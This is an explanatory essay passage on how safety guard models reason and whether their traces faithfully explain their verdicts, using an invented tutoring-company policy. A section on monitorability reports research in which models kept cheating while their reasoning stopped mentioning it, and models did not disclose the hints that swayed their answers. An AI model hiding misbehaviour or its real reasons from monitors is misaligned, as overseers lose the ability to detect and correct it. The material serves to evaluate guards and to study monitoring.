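1. **Intent.** The guard states what the user is trying to do, including anything hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. **Policy.** It picks out the numbered rules that seem relevant and assesses the message against each of them.
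3. **Verdict.** It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the broken rules.

Intent comes first because people often disguise harmful requests. Li and colleagues argue that a guard should settle what the person wants before it considers which rule applies, and they found this more robust than mixing the two questions. They designed the template partly because a guard that reasons without restrictions tends to skim the policy and rely on ideas of safety from its training.

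The separation would help show why the guard allowed the tutor's photo-app message. If the first stage described the message as small talk about an app, the guard missed the invitation. If the first stage recognised the invitation but the second concluded that a username isn't a contact detail, Rule 1 needs a definition of "contact detail".

Putting intent first could also hide a rule that forbids too much. The student who posted the helpline number plainly meant to help. After writing this down, a guard may allow the post even though Rule 1's wording forbids it, and the officer would then never learn that her rule covers such posts.

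Nobody can read the first two stages in the finished LPG model, because Li and colleagues trained it to replace them with ten latent tokens, internal numerical states that stand in for written reasoning. The model outputs only the verdict and the rule numbers as text. It took about 0.75 seconds per item on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for a general model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. Hiding the stages lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the harder of two benchmarks, so an operator who cares only about verdicts has little reason to use the written version. For the helpline post, the officer would see "unsafe, policy 1" and know which rule to check, but she wouldn't know what to change in it.

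How the model learned its stages also affects how to read such traces. Li and colleagues had a larger model write the training examples and gave it the correct verdict in advance so that its reasoning would support the label. This keeps the reasoning consistent with the verdict, but each example justifies an answer the larger model already had.

AdaGuard, built by Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One, has a different structure. It first describes the input, and then, for each rule, it describes the rule's scope in isolation, compares the input with it, and answers. The description of scope is especially useful to a policy's author because it is like having a reader explain what the rule means. If AdaGuard described Rule 1 as covering "phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses", the officer could notice that usernames were missing even though the message in front of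 her contained none.

### When the guard decides whether to reason

AdaGuard can write out its reasoning for every rule, for none, or for only some. In the selective mode, it labels each rule as high or low difficulty for the given message and writes out its reasoning only for the high-difficulty rules.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues labelled the difficulty of training examples by how far three models agreed on a verdict. In a later training stage, whenever AdaGuard chose to reason, they also had it judge the same message and rule without reasoning. AdaGuard received the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong. It received slightly less than the standard reward when reasoning made no difference to the verdict on an easy case.

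By the end of training, on the rules where the higher-scoring version chose to reason, reasoning had corrected about 23% of the verdicts and turned about 17% from right to wrong. It helped overall, but more than two in five of the changes were harmful. Average F1 across the six datasets was 89.3 without reasoning, 89.7 with reasoning on every rule, and 90.3 in the selective mode. The gains were larger on difficult rules, but these averages suggest that the main reason for a policy author to turn reasoning on is to have an explanation to read.

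The selective mode is a poor choice for finding overreach, because a guard will tend to treat a case as easy when the overreach comes from clear wording. AdaGuard would probably block the helpline post without writing any reasoning, since a phone number looks like an easy match for a rule against contact details. While the officer is still revising the policy, she should have the guard reason about every rule.

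The difficulty labels could still help her find contested cases, because they are derived from disagreement between models. If the guard often labels messages as difficult to judge under a rule, the rule may be ambiguous. But a coded or garbled message can be difficult to judge even under a clear rule, so she would have to read the messages before concluding that the wording is at fault.

### How often the verdict is right

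A trace is a poor guide to the policy if the guard has simply made a mistake. In OpenAI's main internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for all of them. OpenAI reports these results:

| Model | Items with every policy labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
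| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safeguard training | 32.5% |

The 120b model can score 46.3% and still get most individual policies right. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per item, but suppose it was ten. If the model had the same chance *p* of getting each policy right, and its errors were independent, then *p*¹⁰ = 0.463 and *p* is about 92.6%.

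Errors may not be independent, however. The strict score is compatible with an accuracy per policy anywhere from 46.3%, if every failed item had all ten labels wrong, to 94.6%, if each had only one wrong.

Nor does the score measure guard error alone, since some failures may come from policy text that didn't express what OpenAI's experts intended.

Both model sizes reached an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a public dataset of messages that people sent to a chatbot. Mozilla.ai measured false positive rates of 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, two sets of prompts used to check whether a model flags harmless content that resembles a violation. All these figures depend on the policy in the prompt as well as on the model.

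Even a much more accurate guard would leave the officer with many errors to rule out. In the invented week, the guard agreed with the policy's text on almost 99% of messages, yet its own errors caused about half of its wrong flags.

Guards can also reach verdicts that don't depend properly on the rules they are given. Li and colleagues took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the guard now called the content safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, called it safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard that accepts an operator's rules, did so in only 36%, so it mostly kept flagging content that the remaining rules allowed. On another test, changing the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter, reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

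The officer can look for some of these errors by checking each line of a trace against the policy. Every line of the invented helpline trace is consistent with Rule 1, which points to a fault in the policy's wording. If the trace had instead cited a rule against "phone numbers and links", which the policy doesn't contain, she would suspect the guard. Some guard errors leave no sign in the trace, so a trace that matches the policy doesn't prove that the policy is at fault.

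### Guards that write no reasoning

Many operators will want a faster model for live messages. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes decision models, which return only scores, as an emerging family. One such model, PolicyLM-1.7B, which the company Musubi released in October 2026, reads an operator's policy and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories in a single pass. It is fast enough for live chat.

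Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced another decision model the same month. CoPE-B-S1 generates no output tokens, because the software reads the answers from the model's processing of the prompt. On Zentropi's own benchmark of how well models follow policy changes, it scored 0.766, compared with 0.634 for the company's previous text model.

CoPE-B-S1 can answer many policy questions together with little extra computation. This is difficult because a model's answer to one question can influence its answer to another in the same prompt. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests separately re-asking any question it answered with low confidence before taking a sensitive action.

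A policy author can learn less from a score than from a trace. A score of 0.55 for the tutor's photo-app message would suggest that the case is close, but the officer couldn't tell whether the doubt concerned the word "contact" or the tutor's intention. She could learn more by splitting the rule into separate criteria, such as one that counts usernames as contact details and one that doesn't. If a message scores high on the first and low on the second, its treatment depends on the missing definition. This only works for ambiguities she has already thought of, whereas a trace may reveal one she hasn't.

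One compromise is to develop the policy with a reasoning guard and enforce it with a decision model. Checking the company's 10,000 weekly messages one after another would take about 23 hours at the speed Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on low effort. That is fast enough for testing, but students would notice an eight-second delay in a chat. OpenAI uses a related arrangement in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers select content that might be relevant and Safety Reasoner then reviews it.

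The two models may interpret the same text differently. Suppose the reasoning guard excludes usernames from "contact details" while the decision model includes them. The officer reads the trace, adds "including usernames" to Rule 1, and sees the reasoning guard's verdict change. Nothing changes for the tutors, because the decision model was already blocking usernames. It would be worse if she wrote an exception for public helplines that changed the reasoning guard's verdict but not the decision model's, because the exam board's number would stay blocked even though her test had succeeded.

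There is no good figure yet for how often such pairs of models disagree, but AdaGuard's results suggest that disagreement could be common. In cases where AdaGuard chose to reason, turning the reasoning on or off changed whether about 40% of its verdicts were correct, even though the model and the text stayed the same. At an October 2026 workshop on the issue, ROOST and Musubi invited operators to run one policy through several models and see where the verdicts differed.

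The officer should therefore test each revision on the model that will enforce it, and treat the reasoning guard's traces as suggestions about what to revise. If the two models disagree, the rule may be ambiguous, as it may be when human readers disagree. But she can't use one model's trace to explain the other's verdict. If a tutor appeals against a block by the decision model, the company could send the message to the reasoning guard and replace the old verdict with the new one, so that the tutor at least receives a rationale from the model whose verdict stands.

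## Whether the explanation gives the real reason for the verdict

The safeguarding officer reads explanations to decide what to edit. When the guard's explanation for blocking the helpline post is that Rule 1 forbids contact details, she infers that the post would have been allowed if Rule 1 had been worded differently. That follows only if the cited words affected the verdict.

A guard's verdict can vary between runs, so let *p*(*P*) be the probability that it flags a particular message under policy *P*. Let *P′* be the same policy with the cited clause deleted or reworded. The effect of the clause on the verdict is *p*(*P*) − *p*(*P′*). If the effect is close to 1, the verdict depended on the clause. If it is close to 0, the guard would have flagged the message anyway, and editing the clause won't help.

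An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the verdict, which is largely independent of how convincing it is. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation both to make sense to a person and to reflect the model accurately. The helpline rationale makes sense, but that is not evidence that it is accurate. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also separates faithfulness from whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed for the answer.

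An explanation can be unfaithful even when the verdict is correct. Suppose a guard has learned in training to flag every phone number. It blocks a tutor's private number and cites Rule 1. The officer agrees with the verdict and the rationale, but the guard would have blocked the number even without Rule 1. An explanation can also be faithful when the verdict is wrong. If Rule 1 did cause the helpline block, the officer can use the rationale to find the rule she needs to check.

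*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness through prediction. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate, and the paper finds that models' explanations of their own answers do. The officer could try this by asking a colleague to predict the guard's verdict on a public library's number, before and after reading the helpline trace. But explanations that improve predictions on average can still be wrong about a particular verdict, and she edits rules in response to particular verdicts.

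### Experiments with planted hints

Because it is hard to observe directly why a model gave an answer, researchers often plant a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the correct answer in every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the bias.

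Policies often contain worked examples too. If every example with a phone number is a violation, a guard might flag the helpline because of that pattern and then cite Rule 1.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same throughout, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. On some sets of questions, writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, presumably because they needed it less. Matching a phone number to a rule about contact details is more like the questions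 where reasoning rarely changed the answer than like the algebra problems, so a capable guard may not need its trace to reach that verdict.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended this work to models that write long reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

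A model's reasoning sometimes shows such influences. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small open models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. One model's reasoning included "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The hints influenced answers even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the hint's source.

Guo and colleagues also found that a hint shifts the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount on average. If the model gives an answer probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a shift of *d* multiplies them by *e^d*. Suppose a tutor adds "support said this is fine" to a message, and this shifts the log-odds of "no violation" by 2. The probability that the guard flags the message would fall from 95% to 72% in a clear case, but from 60% to 17% in a contested one. The hint matters much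 more in the contested case, where the officer most wants to know the reason for the verdict. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, so this only illustrates what could happen with a guard.

Hint experiments mostly measure whether an explanation leaves out a real cause. A policy author also has to consider whether it cites something that had no effect on the verdict. A guard model is instructed to apply the policy, so it is likely to cite the policy even when the policy didn't affect the verdict. A citation of Rule 1 is therefore weaker evidence of what caused the verdict than an unprompted remark about a dog.

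### How training changes what a trace reveals

Most recent research concerns monitorability, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning can detect behavior such as cheating. This is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because a reasoning trace can reveal cheating while omitting many smaller influences. Traces are often useful for this kind of monitoring. In 2025 OpenAI research described by Naru News, a monitor caught 60% of one type of cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

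Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful. Naru News also describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a different model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model cheated less often but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. Researchers therefore urge developers not to penalise written reasoning heavily in training.

The damage isn't always so large. In a separate incident, OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly reassuring, and its reviewer said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

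Still, reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make them less informative. The ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The ability to control what the written reasoning contains can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its system card for the Astra model, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning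 revealed about theirs.

A guard that only classifies messages has less incentive to hide its reasoning than a model that cheats on its tasks, but a well-meaning operator could still train it to leave some of that reasoning out. If the tutoring company trained its own guard and penalised traces that mention missing exceptions, because tutors find them confusing, the guard could learn to omit those remarks while reaching the same verdicts. The officer would then lose the line that showed her Rule 1 had no exception for public helplines.

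This danger is smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI did not directly optimise its reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding a model for good-looking final answers can also shape its reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the model may produce both.

Leaving a guard model's reasoning alone doesn't make it accurate. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning traces can contain invented content, which can include language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. Comparing the trace with the policy will expose an invented rule, but not a false claim that a real rule decided the case.

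### Tests on guards

Few researchers have tested whether guards' explanations are faithful. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, observe that existing reasoning guards generally come without a faithfulness analysis, but they include one for their own guard, Arbiter. Arbiter writes the best argument that a prompt is safe and the best argument that it is unsafe, briefly compares them, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the exact words that made the prompt unsafe.

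To test the list, Islam and colleagues took unsafe prompts that Arbiter had correctly flagged, deleted the cited words and ran Arbiter again. They did this for nine combinations of training and test data. The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99. It fell to between 0.47 and 0.88 after they deleted the first cited phrase, and to between 0.19 and 0.56 after they deleted all the cited phrases. The cited words clearly mattered, but deleting the harmful words from a request often makes it harmless, so the probability should fall for any reasonably accurate guard. They don't report deleting other words for comparison.

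The prose reasoning did less well. Two people read Arbiter's reasoning on 200 prompts and found that it agreed with the final verdict in only about 85% of them. In some of the other 15%, the reasoning may have reached no conclusion, since it was limited to 40 tokens. In training, Islam and colleagues weighted errors in the verdict ten times as heavily as errors in the reasoning. This is sensible for accuracy, but it trains the model much less strongly to produce reasoning that leads to the verdict.

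A guard may reason that content is harmful and still return "safe", or describe a permitted use and return "unsafe". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the deliberation-to-enforcement gap. The researchers had evaluators score whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it, then trained a guard to do better on both.

Mismatches between a trace and its verdict are useful to a policy author because she can see them without an experiment. If a trace gives reasons why the helpline is harmless but the verdict is "violation", she should suspect the guard before she edits the rule. But a trace can fully support its verdict without having caused it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to write plausible rationales while partly separate internal processes make the decision. In one of their comparisons, a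 standard preference-training method produced slightly more consistent explanations than their own method (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1 on harmful prompts (80.7 against 81.6).

LR-Guard, a newer guard model from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reasons in internal numerical states and produces a readable trace only on request. It learned from Arbiter, and its reconstructed traces are close in meaning to Arbiter's, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89. This similarity shows that LR-Guard can reproduce the kind of reasoning Arbiter would have written, but not that LR-Guard reached its own verdict that way.

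None of these tests edits an operator's policy. The rule-deletion test by Li and colleagues came closest. DynaGuard-8B kept flagging most of the content after they removed the rule that the content broke, so an explanation citing that rule would have misled a policy author who edited it to change the verdict. But Li and colleagues used the correct labels to choose which rule to remove, and didn't check which rule each guard had cited. No published study seems to have deleted the clause cited in a guard's trace and measured how often the verdict changes, so an operator will have to do this for its own guard.

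### Deleting the cited clause

The test for the helpline post takes three steps:

1. Run the post 20 times under the unedited policy and count the violations.
2. Replace Rule 1 with an unrelated rule of similar length, such as "Users may not write in capital letters", and run the post another 20 times.
3. Compare the two counts.

Replacing the rule is a little safer than deleting it, because it keeps the policy's numbering and length the same. Li and colleagues found that even the order of the rules can affect a guard's accuracy.

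| Violations with Rule 1 | Violations without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The verdict depended on Rule 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The guard didn't need Rule 1 to reach the verdict |
| 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | The verdict is unstable, and the difference could easily be chance |

With 18 violations in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 68% to 99%. Even at the low end, the guard would usually block the post with Rule 1 removed, so rewriting the rule is unlikely to be enough.

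The first 20 runs are necessary because a verdict may change between runs for reasons unrelated to the edit. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method because such noise can dominate estimates based on this kind of intervention. The officer should also check that the guard's settings allow its output to vary, since otherwise all 20 runs will give the same output. At eight seconds per run, all 40 runs take a little over five minutes.

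She should also read some of the new traces. If the guard still blocks the post and cites Rule 1 after she has removed it, the trace is unreliable. If it now cites Rule 2, which is about payment, the stated reason is probably a justification for a verdict the guard would have reached anyway. The stated reason may also change between runs of the unedited policy while the verdict stays the same, as researchers have observed with Reddit's rules.

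Removing the whole rule shows whether the rule affected the verdict, but not whether the guard's reading of it did. In the invented helpline trace, the guard assumed that Rule 1 covers everyone's details. The officer can test that assumption with a minimal pair, two versions of the rule that differ in only one respect. She compares "Users may not share contact details" with "Users may not share their own contact details". If violations fall from 20 to 1, the missing words "their own" made the difference. If violations stay at 20 but disappear when she removes the rule entirely, Rule 1 affected the verdict, but the assumption in the trace did not decide it.

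Deletion doesn't work for the photo-app message, because the guard allowed it, and removing a prohibition can't be expected to make the guard block it. The officer could instead add "including usernames" after "contact details" and see whether the guard flags the message. If it doesn't, she could leave the rule alone and replace "the photo app" in the message with the name of a well-known social network. If that changes the verdict, it would suggest that the guard hadn't understood what the tutor was offering.

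### What the test can miss

Suppose the company adds Rule 3, "Users may not post telephone numbers," so that either Rule 1 or Rule 3 is enough to block the helpline post. When the officer removes Rule 1, the guard still blocks the post under Rule 3, and she may conclude that the trace was wrong to cite Rule 1. Her test correctly shows that Rule 1 wasn't necessary to block the post, but Rule 1 was still sufficient.

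A guard with a trained habit of flagging phone numbers would give the same result, so she also needs to remove both rules:

| Policy version | Only Rule 1 matters | Either rule is enough | The guard flags phone numbers by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Rule 1 removed | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Rule 3 removed | Violation | Violation | Violation |
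| Both removed | No violation | No violation | Violation |

This gets slow for long policies. Ten rules have 1,024 possible combinations, and running each one 20 times at eight seconds per run would take almost two days. A faster check is to remove every rule except the one the guard cited. If the guard still flags the post, and stops when she removes that last rule, the cited rule was sufficient to produce the verdict.

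A guard's habits can also make a change in its verdict misleading. A guard might tend to flag phone numbers whenever its policy mentions contact details, whatever the policy says about them. Removing Rule 1 would remove the topic along with the prohibition, so the verdict would change as though the guard had been following the rule. The officer can check for this by reversing the rule to "Users may share contact details." If the guard still flags the helpline, it is responding to the rule's topic rather than its meaning. Song and colleagues used the same contrast in their paired policies for images.

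The result also applies only to the message she tested. Rule 1 might have no effect on the helpline verdict, because the guard's training data included many phone numbers, but it might still determine the verdict on a message containing a postal address.

### Using a trace that may be false

A defender of traces could reply that the policy's author doesn't always need the real reason. A trace that didn't influence the verdict may still contain a reading that the policy's wording allows, and the author can check that reading against the text.

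An explanation can reveal an ambiguity in the policy even if it doesn't give the real reason for the verdict. Suppose the helpline trace contains the line "The rule does not limit whose details it covers", and the deletion test gives 18 violations out of 20 without Rule 1. The line didn't explain the verdict, but it is still true of Rule 1, as the officer can confirm by rereading the rule. A student could read the rule the same way and hesitate to post a helpline number, so it is worth clarifying even if the guard ignores it.

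The reply fails when she wants to know which clause to edit to change the verdict. In the same example, adding an exception for public helplines would make the rule clearer, but the exam board's number would probably stay blocked. If she trusted the trace, she might add a longer exception, then a definition, then examples, and make the policy much worse without changing the verdict.

The reply also leaves little that is special about the guard's explanation. If the officer only wants possible readings of Rule 1, she can ask any capable model to list ten, or ask her colleagues. But the guard's explanation starts from a message somebody really sent, so the ambiguity it reveals is more likely to matter in practice.

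An operator may not need a trace to find the responsible clause. If the decision model returns a stable score, she can remove each of 30 rules in turn and see which removal lowers the score. This takes only 31 quick passes, including one with the full policy. A trace shortens the search by suggesting where to begin. Even an unfaithful trace can also suggest how someone might interpret the words within a clause, which removing rules can't do.

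Whether a trace gives the guard's real reason matters again when it reads the policy in a way people would not. Suppose a trace interprets "contact details" to include the name of a student's school, and ten colleagues all reject this. If the guard is acting on that reading, it is blocking messages in which students name their schools, and the company may need to add a clarification to the policy that no human reader would need. Otherwise, the clarification is unnecessary. The officer can find out by adding "School names are not contact details" to the policy and rerunning the messages that the guard blocked.

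## Locating unclear rules across many decisions

Repeated runs of the helpline post can show whether Rule 1 caused that verdict, but not whether Rule 1 is worth rewriting, because the post may be the only one of its kind this year. A single trace is also weak evidence about the wording because guards make so many mistakes. Guard error caused about half of the wrong flags in the invented week, so an officer who picked one at random, read a persuasive trace and rewrote the cited rule would have about an even chance of editing a rule that had nothing wrong with it.

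A large collection of traces is more useful, because the two causes tend to leave different patterns. A guard that misreads slang or a garbled message could do so under any rule, while a gap in a rule causes repeated trouble with the messages it affects. This pattern can mislead, since a guard that tends to flag phone numbers would make most of its mistakes under Rule 1 even if the rule were clear. The officer therefore gets a list of clauses that may be unclear, and she still has to check each one by removing or rewording it.

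To build the list, the company stores each verdict with the number of the cited rule, marks the messages that show some sign of trouble, and groups them by rule. One week's results might look like this:

| Rule | Messages on which a guard cited it | Messages with a sign of trouble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tutors may not message students after they cancel" | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Rule 2 (payment outside the platform) | 60 | 27 | 45% |
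| Rule 1 (contact details) | 240 | 48 | 20% |

The cancellation rule has the highest share, but with only four messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Rule 2 goes wrong more often than Rule 1, but Rule 1 affects more people. The officer would do well to start with Rules 1 and 2 and wait for more messages about cancellations.

The rules may be unclear when different guard models disagree about a message, when one model's reasoning changes between runs, or when the rules would also support the opposite verdict.

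### Disagreement between guards

Suppose the company gives the policy and the tutor's photo-app message to six guards from different developers. Three answer "no violation", two answer "Rule 1" and one answers "Rule 2". Normalised vote entropy turns this split into a number from 0 to 1:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ÷ log₂ *n*

Here *p* is the share of guards that gave a particular answer, the sum runs over all the answers, and *n* is the number of guards.

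| Answer | Guards | *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rule 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.528 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.431 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 1.459 |

Dividing 1.459 by log₂ 6 (2.585) gives about 0.56. The score is 0 when all six guards agree and 1 when all six give different answers. If the guards may answer only "violation" or "no violation", the highest possible score is 0.39, from a 3–3 split, so the officer shouldn't compare scores from the two formats.

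*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to choose cases for experts to review. It also calculates a score for each label, which here would be each rule. The score is the average entropy of the messages that received at least one vote for the rule, weighted by how many votes for that rule each message received. Suppose Rule 1 received two votes on the photo-app message and six each on the helpline post and a tutor's private number. Its score would be (2 × 0.56 + 6 × 0 + 6 × 0) ÷ 14, or 0.08. One contested message barely raises the score of a rule that guards usually apply in the same way, so the officer should look at individual messages as well as the averages.

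There is reasonable evidence that models disagree on the same texts that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators and sorted texts by whether two people had labelled them the same way. In the more reliable datasets, the models' average agreement with another person was about 0.89 on texts where the two people agreed and 0.66 where they didn't. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict how a person will label a text that divides people. The stronger evidence is that the models also disagreed much more with one another on those texts.

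Still, models may disagree about a rule for reasons that have little to do with its wording. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave five open models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude, and asked whether real chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on more than 85% of them.

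That rule is vague, but the models also differed in how broadly they read rules in general. The researchers looked at conversations where the verdict changed depending on whether a model was told to read the rule narrowly or broadly. Without either instruction, all five models favoured the broad reading on average, some more strongly than others, though on a few rules most of them favoured the narrow one. Two guards could therefore disagree about Rule 1 because one of them reads every prohibition broadly.

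The officer can test for this by adding the same sentence to all six guards' prompts, such as "Apply each rule only to what its words clearly cover." On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, He, Nadeem and colleagues found that such shared instructions generally made verdicts more consistent, although some instructions had little effect on some rules. If the guards then give the same verdict on the photo app, a general sentence about interpretation may fix several rules at once. If their verdicts still differ, they probably interpret the words "contact details" differently.

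Asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule is seems to work badly, though it would be simpler. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's ambiguity as how much people disagree when applying it to concrete cases. The researchers wrote 20 versions of a university speech policy, and 30 American adults applied each version to 20 real campus controversies. The researchers then had a model play 30 invented people with different views. The policy ranking from these simulated judgements had a moderate correlation (0.48) with the human ranking. A model's direct ratings of ambiguity did considerably worse.

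The researchers built a second set of policies to separate how clear a text sounds from how much it divides readers, and on these the direct ratings came out in nearly the reverse order. Rule 1 is short and confidently worded, so a model asked for its opinion might well call it clear. A more specialised rubric can do better. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal in which a model scored prediction-market contracts for clarity, using a rubric that had to be designed specifically for them. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the scores put them in the right order about 75% of the time.

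Dong and colleagues also warn that their scores are only meaningful for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters. This is a problem for the officer's ranked list, because Rule 1 and Rule 2 apply to different messages. Rule 2 may rank higher only because people write more evasively about money than about phone numbers. She can compare two versions of Rule 1 on a fixed set of messages much more confidently than Rule 1 with Rule 2.

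A more serious limitation of measuring disagreement is that it misses errors all the guards share. All six guards would probably block the exam helpline under Rule 1, giving a vote entropy of 0 for a wrong verdict. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, addresses this problem by comparing the rationales behind identical answers, and treats a unanimous answer as better founded when its rationales support one another. If some guards blocked the helpline because "any phone number counts" and others because "this might be the student's own number", their agreement would be partly a coincidence. If all six gave the first reason, the rule's text is probably clear but forbids too much, which only the staff's own labels can reveal.

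### Asking whether the rules support the opposite verdict

The largest study of the remaining signal comes from Reddit. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had a language model audit more than 193,000 moderation decisions made by another model. They wanted an alternative to scoring the moderation model by its agreement with human moderators. When the rules allow a post to either stay up or come down, this scoring counts the model as wrong if it chooses differently from the moderator, even though it has broken no rule. They call this the agreement trap.

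The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, doesn't moderate anything. It receives the post, Reddit's site-wide rules, the community's own rules and precedents, and a proposed decision to remove or approve. It then judges whether the rules support that decision, in a trace with a fixed order:

1. **Logic chain.** It reasons from the rules to the decision.
2. **Policy citation.** It names the rule that the decision rests on.
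3. **Precedent weight.** It rates the weight of precedent as high, medium or low.
4. **Inverse check.** It answers yes or no to whether the opposite decision would also have support.
5. **Defensibility level.** It grades the decision from 1 to 3.

The auditor has to cite a rule before it gives a grade. This is better than having a guard write its rationale after its verdict. But the auditor's input includes the proposed decision, so it could still choose a rule to fit that decision.

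The three grades are:

- **Level 1, robustly defensible:** an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- **Level 2, plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Level 3, indefensible:** no explicit rule authorises the decision, the post complies with the literal wording of the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules don't contain.

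A defensible decision isn't necessarily a good one, because each decision is graded against the written rule. Under the tutoring company's policy, blocking the exam helpline would be overreach, but it would get level 1, the best grade, because Rule 1 plainly authorises it. Passing the photo-app message would be level 2.

O'Herlihy and Català summarise the audits with two numbers. The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions at level 1 or 2, and they aim for at least 90%. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the inverse check came back "yes", and they aim for at most 15%. These are the results for their two main samples, one representative of Reddit's traffic and one with extra contested cases:

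| | Representative sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| Audited decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against human moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Apparent misses that the rules could support | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The last row matters most to a policy author. An apparent miss is a post that a moderator removed and the model approved. In about 80% of these cases, the auditor found that the rules could support leaving the post up. If that is right, retraining the model to follow the rules more closely wouldn't fix most of its misses. The share is similar in the invented week, where 50 of the 65 misses came from loopholes in the text.

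The study attributes these cases to two causes. In some, the rules are ambiguous, and the moderator and the model chose different outcomes that the rules permit. In others, the moderator enforced an unwritten norm. The contested sample had 6,760 disagreements between the model and the moderators. The auditor attributed 1,311 to model error and the other 5,449 to these two causes combined. A policy author would want to separate the two causes, because an ambiguous rule needs clearer wording, while an unwritten norm may need a new rule.

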